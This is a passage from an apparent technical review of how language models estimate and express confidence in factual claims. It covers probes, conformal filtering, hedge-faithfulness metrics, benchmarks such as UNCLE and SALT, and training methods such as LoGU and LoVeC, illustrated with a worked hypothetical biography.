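| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | P(True) | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
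| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement of three more answers | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

DeepSeek's P(True) ranks answers well but is poorly calibrated. It averaged 0.78, although 91% of the answers were right. Giving every answer 0.91 would have produced a better Brier score, 0.083, but would not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A threshold chosen for one source of confidence will therefore not suit another.

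Agreement had the lowest AUROC for both models, which reverses earlier results. When Farquhar and colleagues tested models from 2023 on short questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True). Liu and Wu tested two small models from that period and, after rescaling each source on checked claims, also got slightly better Brier scores from agreement than from P(True) or stated confidence. Newer models may be better at judging their own answers, and Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size. The methods also differ, since Meyer and colleagues compared the wording of the answers, while Farquhar and colleagues compared their meaning. The new figures are also imprecise because there were only eight or nine errors per model.

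Stated confidence varies with how the prompt asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again, once in different words and once as the probability of being wrong. The confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and for 4–9% of answers it crossed a threshold of 0.8.

The evidence for biographies is more limited. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people from the FActScore list, with a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. The average confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.88. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.9. Five claims per person probably leave out many of the minor details that models get wrong in longer biographies.

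Labelling errors can badly distort studies this small. The automatic judge marked 20 biography claims as contradicted, but a manual check found that 15 of those labels were wrong. If left uncorrected, each wrong label would have made reasonable high confidence look like overconfidence.

### Probes that read internal activations

As a model writes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads this list and estimates the chance that the token belongs to an error. For a linear probe:

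p = σ(w · h + b)

Here, h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Since p is the chance of an error, the confidence is 1 − p. The "unknown" signal that Ferrando and colleagues found responds to an entity's name, but a probe can also score every later word.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. A model first answered thousands of prompts that called for many names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each of these items and labelled it supported, unsupported or undecidable. The researchers trained the probe to predict these labels from activations about 95% of the way through the model's layers. The probe scores each token, and an item gets the highest score among its tokens because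 often only one part is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A second version of the probe, which also trained small additions to the model, reached 0.90. Unlike the linear probe, these additions can change what the model writes, so training penalised such changes.

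Once trained, a probe adds almost no computing time and can flag an error before the sentence ends. Labelling answers for training is expensive, but labels for one model's answers also produced useful probes for other models. The main obstacle is that a probe needs the model's activations, which companies don't normally share with outside users.

A probe also learns from any errors in its labels. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 items. In another check, Claude caught 81% of 904 errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

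For obscure entities, it matters that the biographical prompts were about famous people and that the researchers counted items as errors when they couldn't determine whether they were true. Little-known facts are the hardest to confirm on the web, so a probe trained this way may partly learn to flag whatever is poorly documented, including true claims. The focus on names, dates and citations can also miss claims such as "Marten married", which contains no such item apart from Marten's name, although the researchers noticed that their probes sometimes flagged broader claims too.

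### Tasks with exact answers

Amit and colleagues built a benchmark, SALT, that uses no judges or web searches. Each task has exactly one correct long answer, so a program can check every number or letter. Tasks include multiplying two matrices, predicting a program's output and writing the complement of a DNA sequence. The researchers tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

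Confidence was much less useful for single elements than for whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix. Within one answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 on single elements, which is little better than chance, but they ranked whole lines significantly better. Word probabilities were better than stated confidence on both calibration and ranking. Meyer and colleagues didn't test word probabilities, so their good results for stated confidence don't contradict this.

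Amit and colleagues compared otherwise identical models with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning before answering made errors harder to find. In relative terms, reasoning raised precision by 78% and reduced calibration error by 61%, but it lowered AUROC by 23%. The better calibration came entirely from the higher precision. One possible reason for the lower AUROC is that the model works out its conclusions first and then copies them into the final answer, so every word there looks probable, whether right or wrong. Reasoning helps models produce stored facts about obscure people, but if this result carries over to biographies, the remaining errors would be harder to spot from word probabilities.

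SALT also offers evidence that early errors cause later ones. In the DNA task, the researchers changed letters the model had already written and had it write the next one again. Adding errors made the next letter less accurate, and correcting errors made it more accurate, but by a smaller amount. Each letter depends only on the input, so the earlier letters should have made no difference. The effect could be stronger in a biography, where facts do depend on one another.

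It is uncertain how far this applies to factual claims, because a model that makes a mistake in a long multiplication has all the information it needs, while a model that invents a birth year does not.

### Cutting claims with a guarantee

A confidence for each claim makes it possible to delete the doubtful ones, but someone has to choose the threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto choose it so that what remains of a new answer is free of errors with a set probability, such as 80%. They call the method conformal factuality, after conformal prediction, the statistical technique behind it. Let α be the accepted failure rate, here 20%. The algorithm is:

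1. Collect n questions, have the model answer them, and split the answers into claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence from any source, and have people check whether it is true.
3. For each answer, record the highest confidence of any false claim. Keeping only the claims above this value would make the answer free of errors. If the answer has no false claims, record zero.
4. Sort the n recorded values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
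5. In each new answer, delete every claim that isn't above the threshold, and have a model join the rest into a text.

Suppose people have checked nine biographies, and the recorded values are 0.30, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.93. With α at 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.82. Marten's biography then keeps only the claims at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90: "Ilse Marten was a Belgian cyclist who raced in the 1930s." This removes all four false claims, but also three true ones, including the national title.

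The guarantee follows from counting. Marten's biography also has a value, 0.55, but nobody knows it until someone checks the claims. If the question about Marten comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth-lowest old value is therefore at least 8/10, and whenever this happens, the method deletes every false claim.

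The guarantee holds no matter how good the confidences are. Even random numbers would give the same guarantee, but the threshold would be so high that little text remained. The guarantee does require the new questions to resemble the old ones. More precisely, the questions must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new ones together would not change the probabilities. If the threshold was chosen on biographies of film stars, for example, the guarantee does not extend to biographies of 1930s cyclists.

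Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 50 people from the FActScore list, which they checked themselves. Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of errors. With agreement as the confidence score, the method raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. It removed the date and place of birth and an award nomination from the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept his newspaper, books and teaching. On ordinary search questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without errors by 15 percentage points.

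So much text is removed because the standard is strict. If errors are independent, each claim in a 30-claim biography must have a 99.3% chance of being right for the whole biography to have an 80% chance of containing no errors. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen share of the remaining claims is true, but they found that it brought little improvement.

The 80% guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of checked answers. When thresholds were chosen on 25 biographies, the actual share of answers without errors varied between sets with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Checking more answers would reduce this variation.

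### When the average hides obscure people

A guarantee that holds on average can fail badly for a small group. Suppose 90% of questions concern famous people and 10% obscure ones. If the shortened biographies are free of errors 85% of the time for famous people and 35% for obscure ones, the overall rate is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%. The method meets an 80% guarantee, even though 65% of the biographies of obscure people contain an error.

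Liu and Wu looked for such gaps in biographies by Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They took 8,541 people from a collection of Google queries and placed them in 77 overlapping groups by nationality, sex, profession and the number of properties in their Wikidata entry, a rough measure of obscurity.

Liu and Wu first examined confidence in single claims. After standard rescaling on checked claims, the agreement score for Llama's biographies was off by about 1.5 points over the whole dataset, but by about 24 points for people from Europe or the Middle East with few Wikidata properties. These figures are the square roots of the average squared errors they report. The five groups where a correction could help most all consisted of people with few properties.

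The multi-group method corrects for this by using group membership. One version repeatedly finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by size, and shifts the confidences there. Another fits a single formula that uses a claim's raw confidence and the person's groups to predict whether the claim is right. This second version reduced the error for the worst group from 24 points to about 8 and also slightly reduced the overall error.

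Deletion thresholds can vary by group in the same way. The method starts with one threshold for everyone, finds the group whose rate of error-free answers is furthest from the target, and sets a new threshold from that group's checked answers. It repeats this for the next group until the results stop improving. With a target of 90%, the formula-based version reduced the gap between the actual and target rates for people with few Wikidata properties from 6.6 points to 1.2 for Mistral, and from 5.6 to 1.7 for Llama. With the simpler thresholds, the groups that improved most included people with very many properties as well as people with few.

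The multi-group versions kept about as much text overall as the ordinary ones, but the amount kept from a single biography could change a lot. With a 90% guarantee, the simplest method reduced Llama's biography of the actor Henry Cavill to one claim, that he was born in Jersey, while the formula-based multi-group version kept nine claims. For the Greek philosopher Anaximander, both ordinary methods deleted everything, and both multi-group versions kept five claims. These examples aren't typical, because Liu and Wu chose them to show the benefit. A group with more confident errors needs a higher threshold, so biographies of obscure people would often become even shorter.

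Liu and Wu had Llama 2 7B check the claims against Wikipedia, so some of the apparent overconfidence about obscure people may come from gaps in Wikipedia's coverage. In that case, the correction would make the system delete true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

The method also needs many checked answers from every group. When Liu and Wu repeated the test on 683 people from the FActScore study, using 546 biographies to set the thresholds, the multi-group thresholds did no better than the ordinary ones, probably because each group was too small. Everyone in the main dataset had appeared in a Google query or its matching Wikipedia article and had a Wikidata entry. For someone like Marten, who has no entry, the system would have no basis for choosing a group's threshold.

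## What a hedge in the text means and how it is scored

Repeated answers and probes can give each claim a confidence, but the reader sees only the words. "Marten possibly died in 1988" signals that the date is doubtful without putting a number on the doubt. To score this hedge, an evaluator has to turn "possibly" into a number and decide what the number should match. Researchers use three standards:

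- A hedge is accurate if it is calibrated, so that it matches how often such claims are right.
- A hedge is faithful if it matches the model's own confidence in the claim, whether or not that confidence is justified.
- A hedge is informative for readers if it leads them to sound forecasts, so that the answers they consider 70% likely are right about 70% of the time.

These standards can conflict. Suppose a model gives 1911 as Marten's birth year in 18 of 20 attempts, but claims with this much agreement are true only 60% of the time. "Almost certainly born in 1911" would be faithful, because the model's confidence is about 90%, but it would overstate how likely the claim is to be true. A phrase that means 60% would be accurate but unfaithful. Suppose also that the model writes "I believe" before all claims of this kind and nowhere else. Someone who had studied the model would know that the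 phrase means 60%, but ordinary readers might take it to mean 80%, which would make their forecasts too high.

### Matching the model's own confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined a score for faithfulness:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in an answer

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on the text. A flat statement has a decisiveness of about 1, and a hedge lowers it. The score penalises both needless and missing hedges.

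The biography of Marten states all ten claims without hedging, so its faithfulness equals the model's average confidence, 0.613. If the model wrote "possibly died in 1988" and readers took "possibly" to mean 40%, the gap between the wording and the model's confidence in that claim would shrink from 0.8 to 0.2, and faithfulness would rise to 0.673.

Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on short factual questions, including PopQA, a set that covers many obscure entities. They measured a model's confidence in an answer by how well that answer agreed with 20 repeated answers to the same question, and used Gemini Ultra to rate how decisive each answer sounded. To compare models fairly, they averaged faithfulness across ten confidence levels, weighted equally. On this scale, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5.

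With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA from 0.54 to 0.70, the best result in the study. Adding worked examples lowered it to 0.53. GPT-4 did best with the examples, at 0.63.

Even 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that phrased every answer as a coin toss, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75. If confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is on average 0.25 away from 0.5. A model can therefore raise its score by hedging more often without hedging the right claims. That seems to be much of what happened here, since Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence in two of the best-scoring cases.

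*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics and science questions. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, still below the score for constant hedging. The wording of the instruction made little difference. The paper's own method, also called MetaFaith, uses a language model to write more elaborate prompts that instruct the answering model to reflect on its confidence and express it. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

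Liu and colleagues also show that faithful hedging and well-calibrated confidence are different goals. They compared the two for each model across datasets and prompts, and found little relation for about half the models. For the four Tulu models, the correlation between faithfulness and calibration error was 0.30 to 0.58, so their hedges tended to be more faithful where their confidence was less accurate. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales confidence to match accuracy, raised faithfulness in eight of 16 tests and lowered it in five.

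All these scores depend on how accurately the judge rates hedges. Liu and colleagues compared their judge's decisiveness scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.67 for short answers with added hedges and 0.68 for 800 longer texts. The scoring method from the 2024 study reached only 0.21 on the short answers, which is another reason to treat that study's results with caution.

These tests measure a model's confidence by how much its repeated answers agree, so a model that gives the same wrong birth year every time can state it without hedging and still be scored as perfectly faithful.

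### Matching what readers conclude

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge an answer by the forecasts that people make after reading it. Someone asks a model for a paragraph, reads it and later faces a related question, such as the year of Marten's birth. From the paragraph, the reader gives each possible answer a probability. In the simplest version of their definition, the model is linguistically calibrated if, for every probability β:

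P(reader's top answer is right | reader gives it probability β) = β

The definition applies to a particular reader, since two people may understand "I believe" differently. It also covers more than hedges on single claims. A paragraph that gives two possible birth years with a probability for each can lead to a good forecast, while one that doesn't mention the birth year gives the reader no basis for a forecast. Band and colleagues therefore consider abstention worse than a well-calibrated guess.

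They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two steps. The first step taught it to express confidence in its claims. Llama wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request, and a stronger model summarised them, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, for example, the summary would express about 90% confidence in that answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the summaries.

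The second step used reinforcement learning on trivia questions:

1. A language model turns a question into an open request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. Llama writes the paragraph.
3. An artificial reader, made of two smaller trained models, lists the answers that the paragraph allows and gives each a probability.
4. Llama receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, with adjustments that keep the probabilities consistent and the text close to what it wrote before.

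Because the reward is logarithmic, its expected value is highest when the reader's confidence in an answer matches the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a paragraph leaves the reader with two possible birth years, and the model's preferred year has a 60% chance of being right. If the text makes the reader 60% sure of that year, the expected reward is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67. If it makes the reader 95% sure, the expected reward falls to −1.23. Making the reader less than 60% sure would also lower the expected reward.

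On new trivia questions, human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from this model's paragraphs than from those of a version trained only to be correct, and accuracy was as good or better. The improvement carried over to science and medical questions in tests with simulated readers. Models based on GPT-4 were far more accurate but had similar calibration, so a less accurate model can still convey uncertainty well.

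The readers were told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. This isolates the effect of the text, but people normally combine what they read with what they know, so they may discount a hedge or a confident statement.

Band and colleagues also asked the model for biographies of 500 people from the FActScore list, although it had no training on biographies. Claude 2 split the answers into claims and converted the hedges to probabilities, using phrases that people had rated in an earlier study. The model was more accurate and better calibrated than models trained without confidence statements. Part of the accuracy gain came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

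One of these biographies gives 75% confidence that the racing car designer Rory Byrne was a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, then expresses uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African. The hedge correctly marks his birthplace as doubtful, but a reader who took it literally would assign all the probability to two wrong countries.

### UNCLE

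Hedges in open-ended biographies are hard to compare because one model may hedge a birth date that another leaves out. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from Wikidata, solves this by specifying the aspects that each answer must cover. A typical prompt asks for a paragraph on the film *V for Vendetta* that includes its length, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards.

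The benchmark has about 4,000 such requests on 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. It also has more than 20,000 short questions, one for each aspect of a request, with reference answers. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers each short question five times. If at least one answer is right, the aspect counts as known, and otherwise as unknown.
2. The model writes the paragraph. The prompt tells it to express uncertainty about any aspect it is unsure of.
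3. GPT-4o compares the paragraph with the reference answers and labels each aspect correct, incorrect or uncertain. An aspect that the paragraph doesn't mention counts as incorrect.

In a check of 100 samples, human annotators found that 5% of GPT-4o's labels for long answers were wrong.

Suppose a request covers ten aspects, and the model has learned the facts for six of them. It states five of those correctly and hedges the sixth. Of the other four, it hedges two and gets two wrong.

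| | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Unknown | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

UNCLE's five measures are different fractions of these counts:

| Measure | What it divides | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Correct aspects by all aspects stated without a hedge | 5/7 = 71% |
| Uncertain accuracy | Hedged unknown aspects by all hedged aspects | 2/3 = 67% |
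| Known-to-correct rate | Known aspects stated correctly by all known aspects | 5/6 = 83% |
| Unknown-to-uncertain rate | Hedged unknown aspects by all unknown aspects | 2/4 = 50% |
| Expression accuracy | Known aspects stated correctly plus hedged unknown ones, by all aspects | 7/10 = 70% |

Expression accuracy depends heavily on a model's knowledge, so it is less suitable as an overall score than it seems. A model with knowledge of nine of ten aspects would score 90% without hedging at all if it stated those nine correctly and invented the tenth.

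Yang and colleagues prompted ten models, the newest from 2024, to express uncertainty, but each hedged less than 10% of the aspects outside its knowledge, in both long and short answers. The table shows percentages for six of the models.

| Model | Unknown aspects hedged, long answers | Unknown aspects hedged, short answers | Uncertain accuracy, long answers | Uncertain accuracy, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
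| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 32.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 13.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.8 | 2.9 | 29.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.1 | 2.4 | 41.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.0 | 4.1 | 57.8 | 31.2 |

Models wrote few hedges, and often hedged about the wrong aspects. In Claude's long answers, only about one hedge in twelve concerned an aspect that counted as unknown.

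Yang and colleagues conclude that models hedge more often in short answers than in long ones. For unknown aspects, their results show this for only eight of the ten models; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hedged fewer unknown aspects in short answers. These two models probably still hedged more in total. The total number of hedges equals the number of hedged unknown aspects divided by uncertain accuracy, which is the share of hedges that fall on unknown aspects. If both formats covered the same aspects, GPT-4 hedged about 1.5 times as often in short answers as in long ones, and GPT-3.5 about three times as often. The extra hedges were on facts that the models could produce, so they did not warn readers about unknown ones.

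Models can also hedge too much. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B ten worked examples of uncertain answers, it hedged 86% of unknown aspects in short answers but correctly stated only 23% of known ones. In long answers, the share of unknown aspects it hedged rose to only 12.5% with the same examples, and to 41% after training with the LoGU method.

### Does one right answer in five mean that a model knows?

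UNCLE's rule for known aspects is too generous. If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that the aspect counts as known is:

P(counted as known) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

A model that is right 20% of the time would pass in 67% of cases, and one that is right 10% of the time would pass in 41%. Lucky guesses are especially likely for aspects with few plausible answers, such as a person's citizenship or a film's language.

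The rule then treats a sensible hedge as a mistake. In the example of ten aspects, if the model had answered the question about the sixth known aspect correctly only once in five attempts, a hedge would be appropriate, since the model usually gets that fact wrong. Counting that aspect as unknown would raise uncertain accuracy from 67% to 100%, the unknown-to-uncertain rate from 50% to 60%, and expression accuracy from 70% to 80%. Some of the hedges that seemed misplaced in UNCLE may have been on facts like this one. The very low share of unknown aspects that models hedged is harder to explain this way, because these were facts that a model had failed to produce in all five attempts.

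Yang and colleagues suggest taking more samples or adding a category for facts that a model may know. Another problem is that the test puts every hedge in the same category. "Probably 1911" and "I have no information on the date" both count as uncertain, although they warrant very different levels of trust. A better test could compare the strength of each hedge with how many of the five answers were right.

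### When a hedged claim is false

Factual precision has no natural place for a hedge. Suppose the biography of Marten hedges the three claims with a confidence of 0.40 or less: the year of the title, the teaching and the year of death. All three are false. The biography's precision depends on what the evaluator does with them:

| Treatment of hedged claims | Precision |
|---|---|
| Ignore the hedge and check the claim | 6/10 = 60% |
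| Leave hedged claims out of the count | 6/7 = 86% |
| Count a hedged false claim as acceptable | 9/10 = 90% |

If the evaluator ignores hedges, the hedged biography gets the same score as the original, so a model isn't rewarded for warning the reader. A hedge can also be lost by accident, when a splitter turns "possibly died in 1988" into "Marten died in 1988". If the splitter keeps "possibly", the judge has to decide whether a source that gives another year contradicts the claim, and could reasonably decide either way.

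UNCLE leaves hedged claims out of its factual accuracy measure. A model could score 100% on this measure by hedging everything except the claim that Marten was a cyclist, so the other four measures are necessary. A measure that accepted hedged false claims would be even easier to exploit, because a model could invent any number of details and put "possibly" before each one.

An evaluator could instead score the probability that the hedge conveys, using the squared error from the Brier score. If readers take "possibly" to mean 40%, a hedged claim gets a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16 if it is false and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is true. Without the hedge, the penalties would be 1 and 0. Hedging therefore lowers the expected penalty only when the claim has less than a 70% chance of being true. Like precision, this score needs a separate measure of coverage.

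### How readers respond to hedges

People interpret the same phrase differently. Yona and colleagues compared their judge with a survey that asked people what probability they associated with various expressions, and the answers for each expression covered a range. A single number for "possibly" therefore describes an average reader. Numerical statements such as "I estimate 60%" are less ambiguous, though a reader may still distrust the number.

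Evidence on whether hedges make people rely less on wrong answers is more limited. A 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Yona and colleagues, suggests that expressing uncertainty in words can reduce overreliance when people use a model to look for information. Band and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for longer texts, because they measured the forecasts people made after reading. Human judges preferred answers written with MetaFaith's new prompts to those written with a simple uncertainty prompt in 83% of comparisons, but people may prefer an answer without using it more wisely.

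The placement of hedges probably matters more than their number. A hedge on a true claim can make a reader doubt it while accepting an invented date in the next sentence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's long answers in UNCLE could have misled readers this way, since most of their hedges fell on known aspects. For obscure entities, the most useful experiment would give people biographies with known errors and limited time to check them, then measure whether the hedges led them to check true claims instead of false ones.

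### Full Fact's tests of current chatbots

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It scored the answers for factuality, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations. People annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to the rules on voter ID and asylum support.

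Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and others gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies.

Faithfulness scores would detect only some of these problems. An unhedged answer that changes from day to day would score badly, but an outdated figure repeated every time would pass as faithful. Adding "possibly" to a rule that applies only in England would not show where the rule applies.

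A separate Full Fact analysis from August 2026 describes false identifications by Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok said that footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, and that a police video of a recent London rally showed an anti-lockdown protest in 2020. Both errors concern news events, and an unsure chatbot could have told users that it couldn't identify the footage.

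## Training models to mark or leave out uncertain claims

Telling models to express uncertainty makes them hedge only slightly more, and often about the wrong facts. Developers can instead train a model to mark or omit doubtful claims. Most of the methods below begin by fine-tuning on example answers. Some then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Others use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

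### Rewriting false claims as hedges

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, set out to correct two faults. Uncertainty suppression is a model's reluctance to hedge at all, and uncertainty misalignment is hedging about facts it knows. Their method builds training examples from the model's own answers:

1. The model answers a request, such as one for a biography.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into claims and checks each against Wikipedia or search results.
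3. GPT-4o writes a good version that keeps the true claims and turns some false ones into hedges. "Marten was born in 1911" might become "I am not sure when Marten was born".
4. It also writes a bad version that hedges true claims and states false ones flatly.
5. Fine-tuning on the good versions teaches the model to hedge.
6. DPO, which ranks the good version above the original and the original above the bad one, teaches it where to hedge.

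Limiting the share of hedges to α keeps the text readable. A good version with S true claims then contains at most αS/(1 − α) hedges. The biography of Marten has six true claims and four false ones, so a limit of 20% allows at most 1.5 hedges. The good version leaves out the other false claims, so the method teaches the model to omit claims as well as hedge them.

The table shows results for biographies. Factual accuracy is the share of unhedged claims that are true, and uncertain accuracy is the share of hedged claims that concern facts the model gets wrong when asked directly.

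| Model | Training | Factual accuracy (%) | Uncertain accuracy (%) | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 38.8 | – | 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | None, prompted to hedge | 43.6 | 76.6 | 22.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning | 54.5 | 77.1 | 11.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 65.4 | 80.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 51.9 | – | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | None, prompted to hedge | 53.8 | 65.4 | 14.9 |
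| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 58.5 | 69.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 71.4 | 70.9 | 4.8 |

Much of the gain came from leaving claims out. After training, Mistral's biographies averaged 21 fewer false claims but contained only six hedges, so at least 15 false claims disappeared without being hedged. The number of true claims also fell, from 17.7 to 12.3.

The placement of hedges improved less than accuracy did. About 61% of Mistral's original claims were false, so even hedges placed at random would often have fallen on facts it couldn't state correctly. On LongFact, where most claims are true, only 55% of the trained Mistral's hedges and 48% of the trained Llama's fell on such facts. But the trained models' hedges were more specific. A prompted model tended to hedge about the details of someone's early life in general, while a trained one was more likely to hedge about the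 date of birth.

A model trained this way may learn to hedge everything. Readers found the biographies most helpful with a 20% limit on hedges, and less helpful and fluent with a 60% limit. The training data also has to suit the model. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples made from Mistral's answers, Llama's accuracy on biographies was 46.8% instead of 58.5%. DPO narrowed the gap to about two points.

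LoGU hedges claims that a fact-checker found to be false, whereas *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) bases its hedges on the model's own confidence. It estimates this confidence from repeated answers to the same question, adds a matching hedge to each claim without changing what the claim asserts, and fine-tunes the model on the hedged answers. This should make hedges more faithful to the model's confidence, though not necessarily more accurate.

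### A number after each sentence

"I am not sure" doesn't tell a reader how unsure the model is. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, train models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A judge that can read web pages or Wikipedia articles about the entity scores the sentence's factuality on the same scale. With both numbers divided by ten, let c be the confidence and f the factuality. The reward for a sentence increases with:

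f × ln c + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

This score is highest when c equals f. A confidence of 0.9 gives −0.11 for a completely true sentence and −2.30 for a completely false one, so the score heavily penalizes confident errors. The full reward averages this score over the sentences and adds terms for format and informativeness.

If the judge scored each sentence of Marten's biography by its share of true claims, the ideal confidences would be about 7 or 8 for the first sentence, 7 for the second and 3 for the last. A reader would know to doubt the last sentence, but not that the marriage in it is true and the year of death false.

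Zhang and colleagues trained one version with GRPO and another with DPO. For DPO, they paired each answer containing the judge's scores with a copy containing random wrong scores. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on the 183 people from the FActScore human study. The training data came from WildHallucinations, so it contained none of these biography prompts.

| Source of confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation with factuality |
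|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the untrained model | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.11 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.166 | 0.261 | 0.59 |
| GRPO | 0.101 | 0.111 | 0.69 |
| DPO | 0.092 | 0.061 | 0.67 |

Training produced much better calibration than agreement did, but only slightly better ranking of sentences. The trained model was also about 20 times faster because it writes only one answer. Combining the DPO version with agreement raised the rank correlation by about five points on average, so repeated answers still contain information that isn't in the model's own confidence score.

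The trained models' answers were about as long and as accurate as before. LoVeC therefore helps a reader find errors but doesn't remove them.

### Rewards for every level of risk

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted one model to suit people who accept different risks of error. They first stated a confidence threshold t in the prompt and penalised wrong answers by t/(1 − t), but the model abstained about equally often at every threshold.

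They then had the model state a confidence p with each answer. A simple rule turns this into a decision for any threshold: give the answer if p is at least t, and abstain otherwise. In this version, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives:

- reward for a correct answer: 2p − p²
- reward for a wrong answer: −p²

If the model states a confidence p and its answer has a chance q of being correct, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. With a 60% chance of being correct, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, stating 0.95 earns 0.24 and stating 0.3 earns 0.27. The highest expected reward, q², also rises with q, so giving up on a hard question doesn't increase the expected reward.

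In the claim-level version, the model gives a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, and the user interface can highlight the steps whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. During training, the grader checks only whether the final answer is right, so a program combines the steps' confidences into one number and applies the same reward to it.

When the confidences of the steps are multiplied, a model can give a wrong solution a low overall confidence while marking every step as probably right. Ten steps at 0.8, for example, give a product of 0.11. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model can only reach 0.11 by giving that value to at least one step, ideally the weakest. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model's AUROC for single steps was 0.79 after training with the minimum and 0.74 after training with the product, compared with 0.62 before training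 and 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This form of training suits biographies less well than mathematical solutions. One wrong step can invalidate a solution, but a wrong birth year doesn't make the claim about a person's occupation false. Judging a whole biography by whether it contains any error would give the model little information about which claims to doubt.

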